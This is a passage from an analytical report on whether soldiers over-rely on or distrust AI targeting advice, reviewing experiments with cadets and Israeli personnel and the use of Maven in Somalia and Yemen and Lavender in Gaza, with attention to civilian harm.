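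The analysis of wrong advice used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Another part of the paper gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These figures cover only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, and come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice.

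The number of trials confirms this. Four of the nine versions of the test involved AI advice, so 702 civilians with five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The paper reports 1,592. If about half of the advice was wrong, the civilians' 143 mistakes are 18 per cent of the wrong-advice trials, which is almost exactly the model's figure.

Even the second pair includes trials in which wrong advice couldn't mislead anyone, because the person's first answer was already wrong and the advice matched it. To measure how often people abandon a right answer, the count should include only trials in which they first answered correctly and then received wrong advice. The paper doesn't give that number, but we can estimate it roughly from the practice rounds, of which the cadets got 77 per cent right and the civilians 52 per cent.

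| Share of trials in which people followed wrong AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Of trials with wrong advice (model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Of trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (estimate) | about 35% | about 10% |

The last row is only a guide, because it assumes that people were as accurate in the test as in practice. But it shows how a figure of 9 per cent can greatly understate people's tendency to give way. A low figure is similarly misleading in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which AI advice was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7 per cent of all trials, but this was 39 per cent of the trials in which the advice was wrong.

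### Did people reject nearly half of the good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 45.1 per cent of the civilians' trials and 44.4 per cent of the cadets'. The trial counts do not support their conclusion that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The counts also do not support their conclusion that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

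The paper defines algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice, and following advice as changing one's answer to match it. A person whose first answer was right has nothing to change when correct advice arrives. There are four possible cases:

| First answer | Advice | If the person keeps the answer | If the person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing to reject, because the two agree | Loses a right answer that the advice had confirmed |
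| Wrong | Right | Rejects good advice | Accepts good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Rejects bad advice | Follows bad advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeats a mistake that the advice shares | Becomes right despite the advice |

Only people in the second row can show algorithm aversion. The cadets received AI advice in 516 easier trials, and it was correct in about 258. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion. If all were real rejections, the cadets must have started with a wrong answer in at least 89 per cent of the correct-advice trials, although they had been right 77 per cent of the time in practice. The civilians would have had to start with a wrong answer in about 90 per cent of theirs. The counts must therefore include many trials from the first row, in which people kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

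The paper mentions selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but that would have left only about half as many trials as its table reports. The appendix lists the survey questions and adds another regression, but doesn't break the results down by first answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The problem is larger than that, because a group that never changed an answer would score about 50 per cent for aversion however often the advice had agreed with it. Two groups that seldom change their answers will both score a little under 50, as the two groups in the study did.

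Subtracting the reported aversion from the estimated number of correct-advice trials leaves about 29 trials in which cadets accepted a correction and about 78 in which civilians did. If both groups were as accurate as they were in practice, the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed and the civilians about a fifth. The cadets would then have been better at both resisting bad advice and taking good advice. A slight imbalance in how often each group received correct advice would change this estimate a good deal. The researchers could settle the question by sorting their trials into the four rows above.

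Another experiment, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), counted only trials in which the person first answered wrongly and the AI was right. People with experience of AI accepted the correction 47.1 per cent of the time, and people without it 51.0 per cent. In at least some tasks, then, people often reject good advice, even when only these trials are counted.

### Why the rates differ between experiments

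People gave way to the robot in Holbrook and colleagues' study more often than to the advice in the aircraft studies, even after adjusting for how changes were counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed, while the aircraft studies mostly counted changes among all trials with advice. The advice in the aircraft task was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. The summary table in Kahn and colleagues' paper shows that the young civilians changed their answer in 23 per cent of trials with advice, and the cadets in 14 per cent. If people changed only when contradicted, those rates double to 46 and 28 per cent. Even the doubled figures may be too high, because the paper elsewhere gives much lower rates of change, 11.6 and 6.5 per cent.

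The robot's opinion was also harder to check, which tends to increase over-reliance. Once the symbol disappeared, the picture of the building did not show whether enemies or civilians were inside, so participants could check the robot's opinion only against their fading memory of the symbol. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could look at the wings and tail again.

Skill probably matters for the same reason. The civilians could compare the aircraft with the guide, but their practice scores suggest that many did not know how or did not try. The cadets had better reason to trust their own answers.

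Experience with the software can also increase deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the first ten suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were always right, so the radiologists had seen the system give correct suggestions before it gave them wrong ones. Participants in the robot and aircraft tasks never learned whether the advice was good.

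A strike cell resembles the robot experiment in one important way, because its analysts often can't tell from video who somebody is. But they can take more time, compare other intelligence and ask colleagues, none of which the participants could do. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task was not a model of how armed forces identify targets. The aircraft task is closer to a real military job, but both tasks used still pictures, and neither required participants to follow a person through a street or explain a decision to a commander. The online participants said they took the simulated killing seriously, but a wrong answer harmed nobody. The cadets earned a small course bonus for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right.

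In one respect, these experiments may underestimate over-reliance, because participants always gave their own answer first, which can reduce reliance on wrong advice. An analyst who receives a list of names from software sees the suggestion first. Holbrook and colleagues recommend making people think before they see the AI's advice, but their own participants had already answered and still reversed their answers in most cases, so deciding first may not be enough for people who are unsure.

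The experiments also do not measure omission errors, in which people overlook something because the software did not flag it. The robot always gave an opinion, and participants in the aircraft task who received no advice could not revise their answers.

### Does training explain the cadets' result?

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias could work. He added that the cadets' training probably isn't representative of today's military. The study doesn't fully support the headline, because the researchers didn't train anyone. They compared cadets who had already received instruction with civilians who differed from them in many other ways.

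The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. AI tools became much more common in between. Kahn and colleagues accept that this explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI, but argue that the aircraft task had not changed. The pictures were the same, but people may have learned since 2022 that AI can present wrong answers as certain. The cadets also volunteered to take part, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey.

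The cadets may simply have paid more attention than the civilians. A civilian who clicks through an online survey may guess the first answer and see no reason to keep it when the AI disagrees. The cadets still made fewer mistakes after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are a crude measure of skill or effort. There were only five practice rounds with two possible answers each, so a guesser would often get three or four right.

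In the same statistical model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI were the main reason for the cadets' advantage, people with higher AI background scores should have made fewer of these mistakes. The measure may be too rough to detect such an effect. The cadets may also have benefited from general military training, from being selected for ability, or from more confidence in their own decisions.

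There is some evidence that the cadets thought about the quality of the advice. They changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of suggestions from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing, while the civilians changed almost equally often for both. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the descriptions had no connection with whether the advice was right. In a real command post, this habit would protect the cadets only if the claims about testing were true. They treated AI and human advisers almost alike, which suggests caution about advice in general more than a particular understanding of AI.

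Studies outside the armed forces suggest that expertise helps, but only to a degree. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and people recruited online judged teaching decisions with the help of an AI's labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the others about 76 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly without the AI's labels, so the tutors' training seems to have helped them resist bad advice.

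Experience with AI can also make people more reluctant to change their minds without making them better at recognising errors. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who had used AI before accepted slightly fewer good corrections than people who had not. Training that teaches soldiers that AI makes mistakes might have the same effect. They would follow less bad advice, but targeting would be no safer if they also ignored correct warnings, such as one that a building was a clinic.

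The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of cadets to receive AI training before the test and the other half after it. They would then need to report separately how often each half abandoned right answers and how often it accepted corrections.

Armed forces are well placed to run such tests. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that they have unusual control over how their people use technology, through doctrine, testing and training. Sometimes they should train people not to intervene. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely than they would. A bad launch is obvious at once, but a targeting office may never learn whether the man it killed was a fighter. Without that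 information, it can't tell its analysts how far to trust the software.

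## Do serving soldiers trust software less than human analysts?

In two recent experiments, Israeli military personnel approved more strikes when the intelligence came from a human officer than when it came from software. Studies of Australian officer cadets and senior American officers also found little blind trust in machines. But soldiers who approve fewer of a machine's targets don't necessarily reject the incorrect ones, and only the Australian researchers scored participants' decisions as right or wrong.

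### A replica of a targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting and asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to judge strike scenarios. Some participants received intelligence from the software and others from human intelligence officers, and the scenarios varied in how much collateral damage the strike would cause.

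*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan for a study without predicting its result. Participants might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because nobody is clearly accountable for a machine's mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike on the word of a human officer than on the output of software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap between the groups disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

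Men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes, according to a reader who summarised the paper's tables in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study. Approval therefore depends on people's willingness to attack as well as their trust in the source. Random assignment should spread such people evenly between the groups, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. In a real command post, though, whether a strike is approved may depend on who is on duty.

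### The same approval rate with different mistakes

An approval rate combines how often people approve correct targets with how often they approve wrong ones, and the two matter separately. In the invented example below, officers review 100 proposals, of which 80 correctly identify fighters and 20 mistake civilians for fighters. The officers approve 90 of the proposals if they come from a person and 70 if they come from software.

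| Source and behaviour | Fighters approved (of 80) | Civilians approved (of 20) | Approval rate | Civilians among approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human source | 72 | 18 | 90% | 20% |
| Software, officers reject targets at random | 56 | 14 | 70% | 20% |
| Software, officers catch most mistakes | 68 | 2 | 70% | 3% |
| Software, officers reject only good targets | 50 | 20 | 70% | 29% |

In all three software cases, approval is 20 percentage points lower than for the human source. This scepticism saves 16 civilians in one case, but in another it leads to two more civilian deaths and allows 22 more fighters to escape.

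If both groups in the Israeli experiments saw equally good intelligence, the lower approval rate for the software's proposals fits the term algorithm aversion. But people can distrust software more than a colleague and still rely on it too much. In the second row, the officers approve 14 attacks on civilians. If the files contained clear evidence against attacking those targets, the officers would have shown automation bias even though they rejected 30 of the software's proposals.

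The gap may be larger at high collateral damage because people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as research cited by Shereshevsky suggests. Alternatively, participants may have had the same slight distrust of the software in every scenario, but it affected their decisions only when the case for a strike was already close.

Suppose officers believe that human analysts identify the right person 90 per cent of the time and software does so 80 per cent of the time. For a strike that would harm few bystanders, they want to be at least 70 per cent sure of the target, so they approve proposals from both sources. For a strike that would harm many, they want to be at least 85 per cent sure, so they approve only the human analysts' proposals, even though their opinion of the software hasn't changed.

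This would be a sensible way to apply the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The expected advantage is smaller if the target may be the wrong person. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking participants how likely the target is to be correct before asking whether they would approve the strike.

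### Explanations can inform or persuade

In the second Israeli experiment, participants saw three pieces of source data for each strike, according to the same reader's summary. The paper's abstract calls this "explainable AI" and concludes that it reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. But a smaller gap between two approval rates doesn't show that people made better decisions.

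In the invented example, explanations could eliminate the aversion by raising approval of the software's targets from 70 to 90 per cent, but the effect on civilians would depend on which targets the officers had been rejecting. If they had been rejecting most of the civilians, they might go from approving 68 fighters and 2 civilians to approving 72 fighters and 18 civilians, which would add 16 attacks on civilians. If they had been rejecting only fighters, they might go from approving 50 fighters and 20 civilians to approving 80 fighters and 10 civilians, which would prevent 10 attacks on civilians.

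Source data helps an officer catch a mistake only if it looks different when the target is wrong. In Kabul, an explanation might have listed a white Corolla, a stop at a suspected Islamic State location and a computer bag. All three details were real, and they would probably have made an officer more confident about striking the target, who was an aid worker. If an explanation showed that the intelligence linking a man to a phone number was eight months old, the officer would have a reason to check who was using the phone now.

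Another reader of Schneier's post, who said he had worked with intelligence analysts, pointed out that a person who sees some of a system's inputs can't tell whether it has withheld others. If the software displays only the three items that contributed most to its conclusion, the officer may never see the evidence against it.

To find out whether explanations make decisions more accurate, researchers would have to show them for both correct and incorrect targets. Explanations that improve accuracy should lead people to approve more of the correct targets or fewer of the incorrect ones. If approval of both rises by the same amount, the explanations have only made people more willing to strike.

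### Cadets at a simulated gun

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues observed 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy deciding whether to shoot. In August and September 2024, the cadets played gunners who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. They had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried weapons, and they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

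Each cadet watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to aim and fire. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, dressed as a soldier or a civilian. In the other set, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot a person who posed a threat or spared one who did not.

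Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and say most researchers assume that people will give such information at least some weight. They suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, and that some may have ignored the labels because they were warned at the start that the labels could be wrong. The cadets could also check a label by looking at the person's hands.

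However, the cadets were less likely to decide correctly when the person from the cabin held a camera. Dobos and colleagues don't convert this effect into percentages, but if they used the usual logistic model, their estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle and about 29 per cent when the person held a camera. In lower-resolution clips, the figures were about 82 and 14 per cent. The cadets therefore shot most of the people with cameras. They did much better with phones, perhaps because a person raising a camera looks more like someone aiming a rifle.

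Better use of correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes. In this case, ignoring the software endangered the civilians on the screen, even though people often assume human scepticism protects them.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The cadets made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. For the higher-resolution cabin clips, the best estimate is that correct labels had no effect, but they could have changed the 29 per cent to anything between roughly 20 and 40 per cent. The analysis also averages over rifles and cameras, so it could miss a benefit that appeared only when cadets were likely to mistake the object.

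### What American officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed the attitudes of more senior officers in October 2023. They were students at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, which train officers who may become generals and admirals. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, his shorter account, gives a sample of nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. He calls it a convenience sample, meaning it does not represent the armed forces as a whole.

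Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that differ in several features so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

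Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which averaged 0.47 when the number of deaths was highest. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and it was especially low for fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for a strike system "without a human to hold accountable". Officers trusted AI more when international rules governed it, but it made little difference to them whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia also had it.

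Lushenko concludes that military leaders can't take trust in AI for granted. Yet most of these averages are above the neutral point of 0.5, so the officers leaned towards trust more often than distrust. They didn't rate a human analyst, so their answers can't show whether they trust software less than they trust people.

The officers also knew how many civilians had died. A commander deciding on a strike does not, and may have only a claim about the system's precision. In the experiment, trust differed by 0.11 between the least and most precise systems, about a third of the 0.31 drop between the fewest and the most civilian deaths. Officers may object strongly to a system after it has killed many people but be much less wary of one that is likely to do so.

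In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 American cadets who were training at civilian universities to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. The senior officers' reluctance might disappear as these cadets replace them, or the cadets might become more cautious with experience.

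Attitudes also predict behaviour poorly. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets and civilians had almost the same average scores for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often.

### Do legal scholars simply assume automation bias?

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often treat it as a fact that people defer to targeting software, although they have little evidence for this in this setting and ignore research on algorithm aversion. He writes that they have repeated the assumption so often that it could become conventional wisdom. He stresses that his own experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

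His complaint is fair if it concerns evidence from actual targeting offices. But pilots, radiologists and students have all followed wrong automated advice, and participants in the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues usually changed their minds when a robot contradicted them. This research doesn't show that officers approve targets without thinking, but it gives scholars reason to suspect it.

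Shereshevsky and the scholars he criticises are also addressing slightly different questions. His experiment compares approval for human analysts and software, while they fear that human review will become a rubber stamp. An office that approved 95 per cent of its analysts' targets and 90 per cent of its software's targets would show a preference for people, but it might still be approving nearly everything without checking it.

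Surveys also leave out many of the conditions that worry critics. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a legal article, argues that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can all distort human oversight. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that people will have less chance to deliberate if recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey didn't reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

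These conditions don't necessarily make people defer to machines. A tired officer might approve whatever appears on the screen or postpone every difficult case. Critics can't assume that fatigue would reverse the Israeli result without an experiment that varies it.

Orders can also have the same effect as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures may require staff to carry out software recommendations without critical thought. If an officer doubts a target but approves it because a commander has demanded more strikes, training him to distrust software won't help much. Soldiers could therefore be as sceptical as the Israeli participants while their army approves almost everything its software proposes.

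A third reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Targeting software has attracted far more public criticism than human intelligence officers have. Participants who wanted to seem responsible might therefore have been more careful with the software's proposals, which would have widened the gap.

Even a real and lasting aversion to software might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue, on theoretical grounds, that the speed and scale of target production are a more serious danger than deference to software. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while software could produce 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the targets found by people and only half of those produced by software, they would authorise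 90 strikes from the human targets list and 9,125 from the software's.

### Observations that would decide it

Researchers could reuse the Israeli replica but include some targets they know to be wrong, with evidence of the mistake in the files. They would randomly assign each target a label telling participants that it came from software or from a person. If participants approved more wrong targets attributed to software than to a person, despite the same contrary evidence, that would be clear evidence of automation bias. If they rejected more correct targets attributed to software, that would be algorithm aversion, and both could occur in the same group.

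The experiment should then vary the conditions in dispute. Some participants could review ten targets in an hour and others a hundred. Some could work after a night without sleep, and some under a commander who wants a fixed number of strikes by morning. If the pressure made people miss more of the software's mistakes but not more of the human source's, the critics would be right that a survey taken in calm conditions underestimates deference. If people missed more mistakes from both sources, the main problem would be haste. If they still caught the software's mistakes at least as often as the human source's, Shereshevsky's doubts would gain support.

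Armies that use such software could learn much of this from their own records if they logged, for each proposal, which files the reviewer opened, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and what investigators later learned about the target. They would also have to follow up some of the rejected targets. A high approval rate or a short review does not by itself show automation bias, since staff may have good reason to quickly approve most proposals from an accurate system. The disputed reports of reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the software was wrong and what contrary evidence the reviewers could have seen.

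## What happened when armies used targeting software in Somalia, Yemen and Gaza?

American strikes in Somalia harmed civilians more often in the two years after targeting software arrived there than in the two years before. In Yemen, the deadlier of two American air campaigns began more than a year after the military started using the same software in the region. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers described approving names from a computer's list within seconds. In all three places, leaders also relaxed the rules for attacking, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate.

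### From boxes on a video to a map of targets

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Its first product was computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. People label the vehicles, buildings and figures in recorded footage, and an algorithm learns which visual patterns go with each label. It then marks similar objects in new footage. A mark around a truck shows the analyst where to look, but the analyst still has to work out whether the driver is a fighter or a civilian.

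Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and the data company Palantir took over, according to Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System goes well beyond the original detector by combining drone video, satellite images, radar and text in one program, with a map that outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. American forces have also used it in the 2026 war against Iran.

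When software draws a box around a truck, an analyst can check it by looking at the truck. If the larger system links a building to an armed group through a phone signal, an old report and a satellite image, the analyst has to check all three. That extra effort probably makes automation bias more likely with the newer system, even if it is more accurate.

A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows how a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha, and had most of their surveillance on it. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The military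 rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people mistook it for a threat. Without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Better detection gives a commander more people and vehicles to judge but may not help him judge them.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

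The journalist Katrina Manson reports in *Project Maven* (2026) that the software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that month. The Intercept published this investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for those in the last row, which follow from the other rows.

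| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 came from the increase in deaths per strike.

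The higher toll per strike could be partly chance. About 9 of the 64 strikes (one in seven) caused harm, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). With numbers this small, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the share of harmful strikes runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The number of the 153 strikes that involved Maven is classified, so the comparison relies on the date the software arrived at the base. Shabibi acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Even the government may not know the number. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States may not record its use of AI in individual strikes. Shabibi's article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians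 in war, but the published reply gave no figures.

The count of strikes is also uncertain. *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset drawn from Airwars' records and published by a law institute at UCLA, lists 329 likely American strikes against al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in Somalia. U.S. Africa Command had claimed 245 of them. Other forces also bomb Somalia, and Hiiraan Online warns that a broad count can wrongly include their strikes, although a narrow one can miss covert American attacks.

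Estimates of civilian deaths differ even more. The think tank New America estimated that the 219 strikes in Donald Trump's first term killed 6 to 31 civilians, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). The top of that four-year range is less than half of Airwars' minimum for a two-year period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that the military confirmed or for which Airwars judged the evidence fair. Shabibi's figures for two periods within that time total 104, so his count probably includes reports with weaker evidence. The trend could still be real if the quality of the evidence was similar in both periods.

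### Did harm rise because of the software?

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump signed a directive that loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Until then, The War Horse reports, the military had to be nearly certain that it had identified the target correctly and that no bystanders would be hurt. The new rules dropped that requirement and let lower-level commanders approve strikes. The looser rules covered about eight months of Shabibi's first period and all of his second.

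An Amnesty International staff member wrote in Just Security that the organization had investigated five strikes in Somalia between April 2017 and December 2018 and documented 14 civilian deaths. According to The Intercept (2019), Amnesty concluded that the looser rules had allowed mistakes and misidentification. This explanation does not depend on any software, and the period Amnesty investigated began before Maven reached Somalia. Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings.

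In April 2018, four months after Maven arrived, a strike killed a woman and her child after analysts mistook the woman for a man. The military's investigator blamed faulty intelligence, hurried targeting and a strike cell that considered itself inexperienced, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. Any of these could have caused the deaths with or without targeting software. Software that speeds up targeting might add to the hurry, but so might a rule that lets a less senior officer approve the strike.

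Researchers were also looking harder for civilian deaths by the second period. U.S. Africa Command (2019) admitted the two deaths a year after the strike, following a review that its commander ordered because strikes were increasing and Amnesty and Congress had taken an interest. Some of the recorded rise in harm may therefore reflect better reporting.

The number of strikes in Somalia has varied more with the president in office than with the technology. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia*, there were 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. If the military kept using Maven under Biden, as seems likely, the software did not make a high rate of strikes inevitable, though it could have made the later increase easier to carry out.

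Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they don't rule out a benefit. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 28 per cent, and the software cut that higher share by a quarter, the result would be 21 per cent, close to what Airwars recorded. The same figure could also appear if the software had caused the whole increase or had no effect.

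The software may well have done very little at first. Manson reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. If this means that the software found fewer than 30 per cent of the objects present, analysts who relied on it would have missed most of them. If it means that fewer than 30 per cent of its detections were correct, analysts would have had many false alarms and good reason to ignore it. Accuracy may have been higher in Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there.

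A comparison with another war zone could help separate the effects of the software from those of the rules, but Iraq and Syria can't be used because Maven reached them in the same month. Researchers would need to compare strikes made under the same rules with and without the software, which is becoming harder for outsiders to do. Africa Command had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, but it stopped publishing its casualty estimates in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

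### Two campaigns in Yemen

The United States has twice bombed the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, to stop their attacks on ships in the Red Sea. The first campaign, fought alongside Britain, ran from January 2024 to January 2025. The second ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025.

Airwars estimated in June 2025 that the second campaign had killed at least 224 civilians in 52 days, or about 4.3 a day. It counted at least 258 civilians killed by all American actions in Yemen from 2002 until that campaign began. Even if all 258 had died in the first campaign, the rate would have been about 0.7 a day. The real gap between the campaigns must be much wider, because many of the 258 died years earlier. A Yemeni parliamentary committee counted 41 civilian deaths in a single attack in 2009.

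Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already using Maven during the first campaign. In February 2024 its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that the software had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about individual American strikes. The military later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Bloomberg reported that Central Command had also used Maven to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Moore as saying that Maven had become "exceptionally critical to our function".

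The software's arrival therefore cannot explain why the second campaign was so much deadlier. Central Command may have relied on Maven more heavily in 2025, or used a better version, but it hasn't published enough to show this. Other differences are clearer. The second campaign hit more than 800 targets in its first six weeks, by the command's own count, and Hegseth had loosened central control over strikes the month before it began.

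The first campaign concentrated on launch sites, radars and weapons stores, while the second also targeted Houthi leaders in cities. On the first day of the second campaign, the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, wrote in messages published by The Atlantic that the military had positively identified the Houthis' top missile expert walking into his girlfriend's building, and that the building had since collapsed. If he was right, identifying the target correctly did not protect the other people inside.

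Houthi authorities reported about 80 deaths in an attack on the Ras Isa fuel port in April 2025 and 68 in an attack on a detention centre for African migrants later that month. These two strikes may therefore account for well over half of the civilian toll. Central Command said it attacked the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. The port was the intended target, so better recognition software would not have saved the workers there. The strike on the detention centre may have been a failure of identification. The centre stood in a prison compound where a Saudi-led air strike had killed dozens of detainees in 2022, so an up-to-date list of protected sites should have included it.

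An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ) used Airwars data to compare US strikes under different presidents in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that strikes in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president the investigation examined. Armed groups often conceal their losses, which can inflate the ratio. ARIJ linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for protecting civilians, said that targets are often easier to find at night because they are at home, but their families are at home then too.

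### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military used two decision-support systems in Gaza that journalists have described in some detail. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender picks out people. Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

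According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group. Changing phones every few months, moving house often or sharing a chat group with a known militant could raise a person's score. Officers set the score at which someone became a target. At one point early in the war, the list of targets held as many as 37,000 people. Other software alerted the army when a person on the list entered his home.

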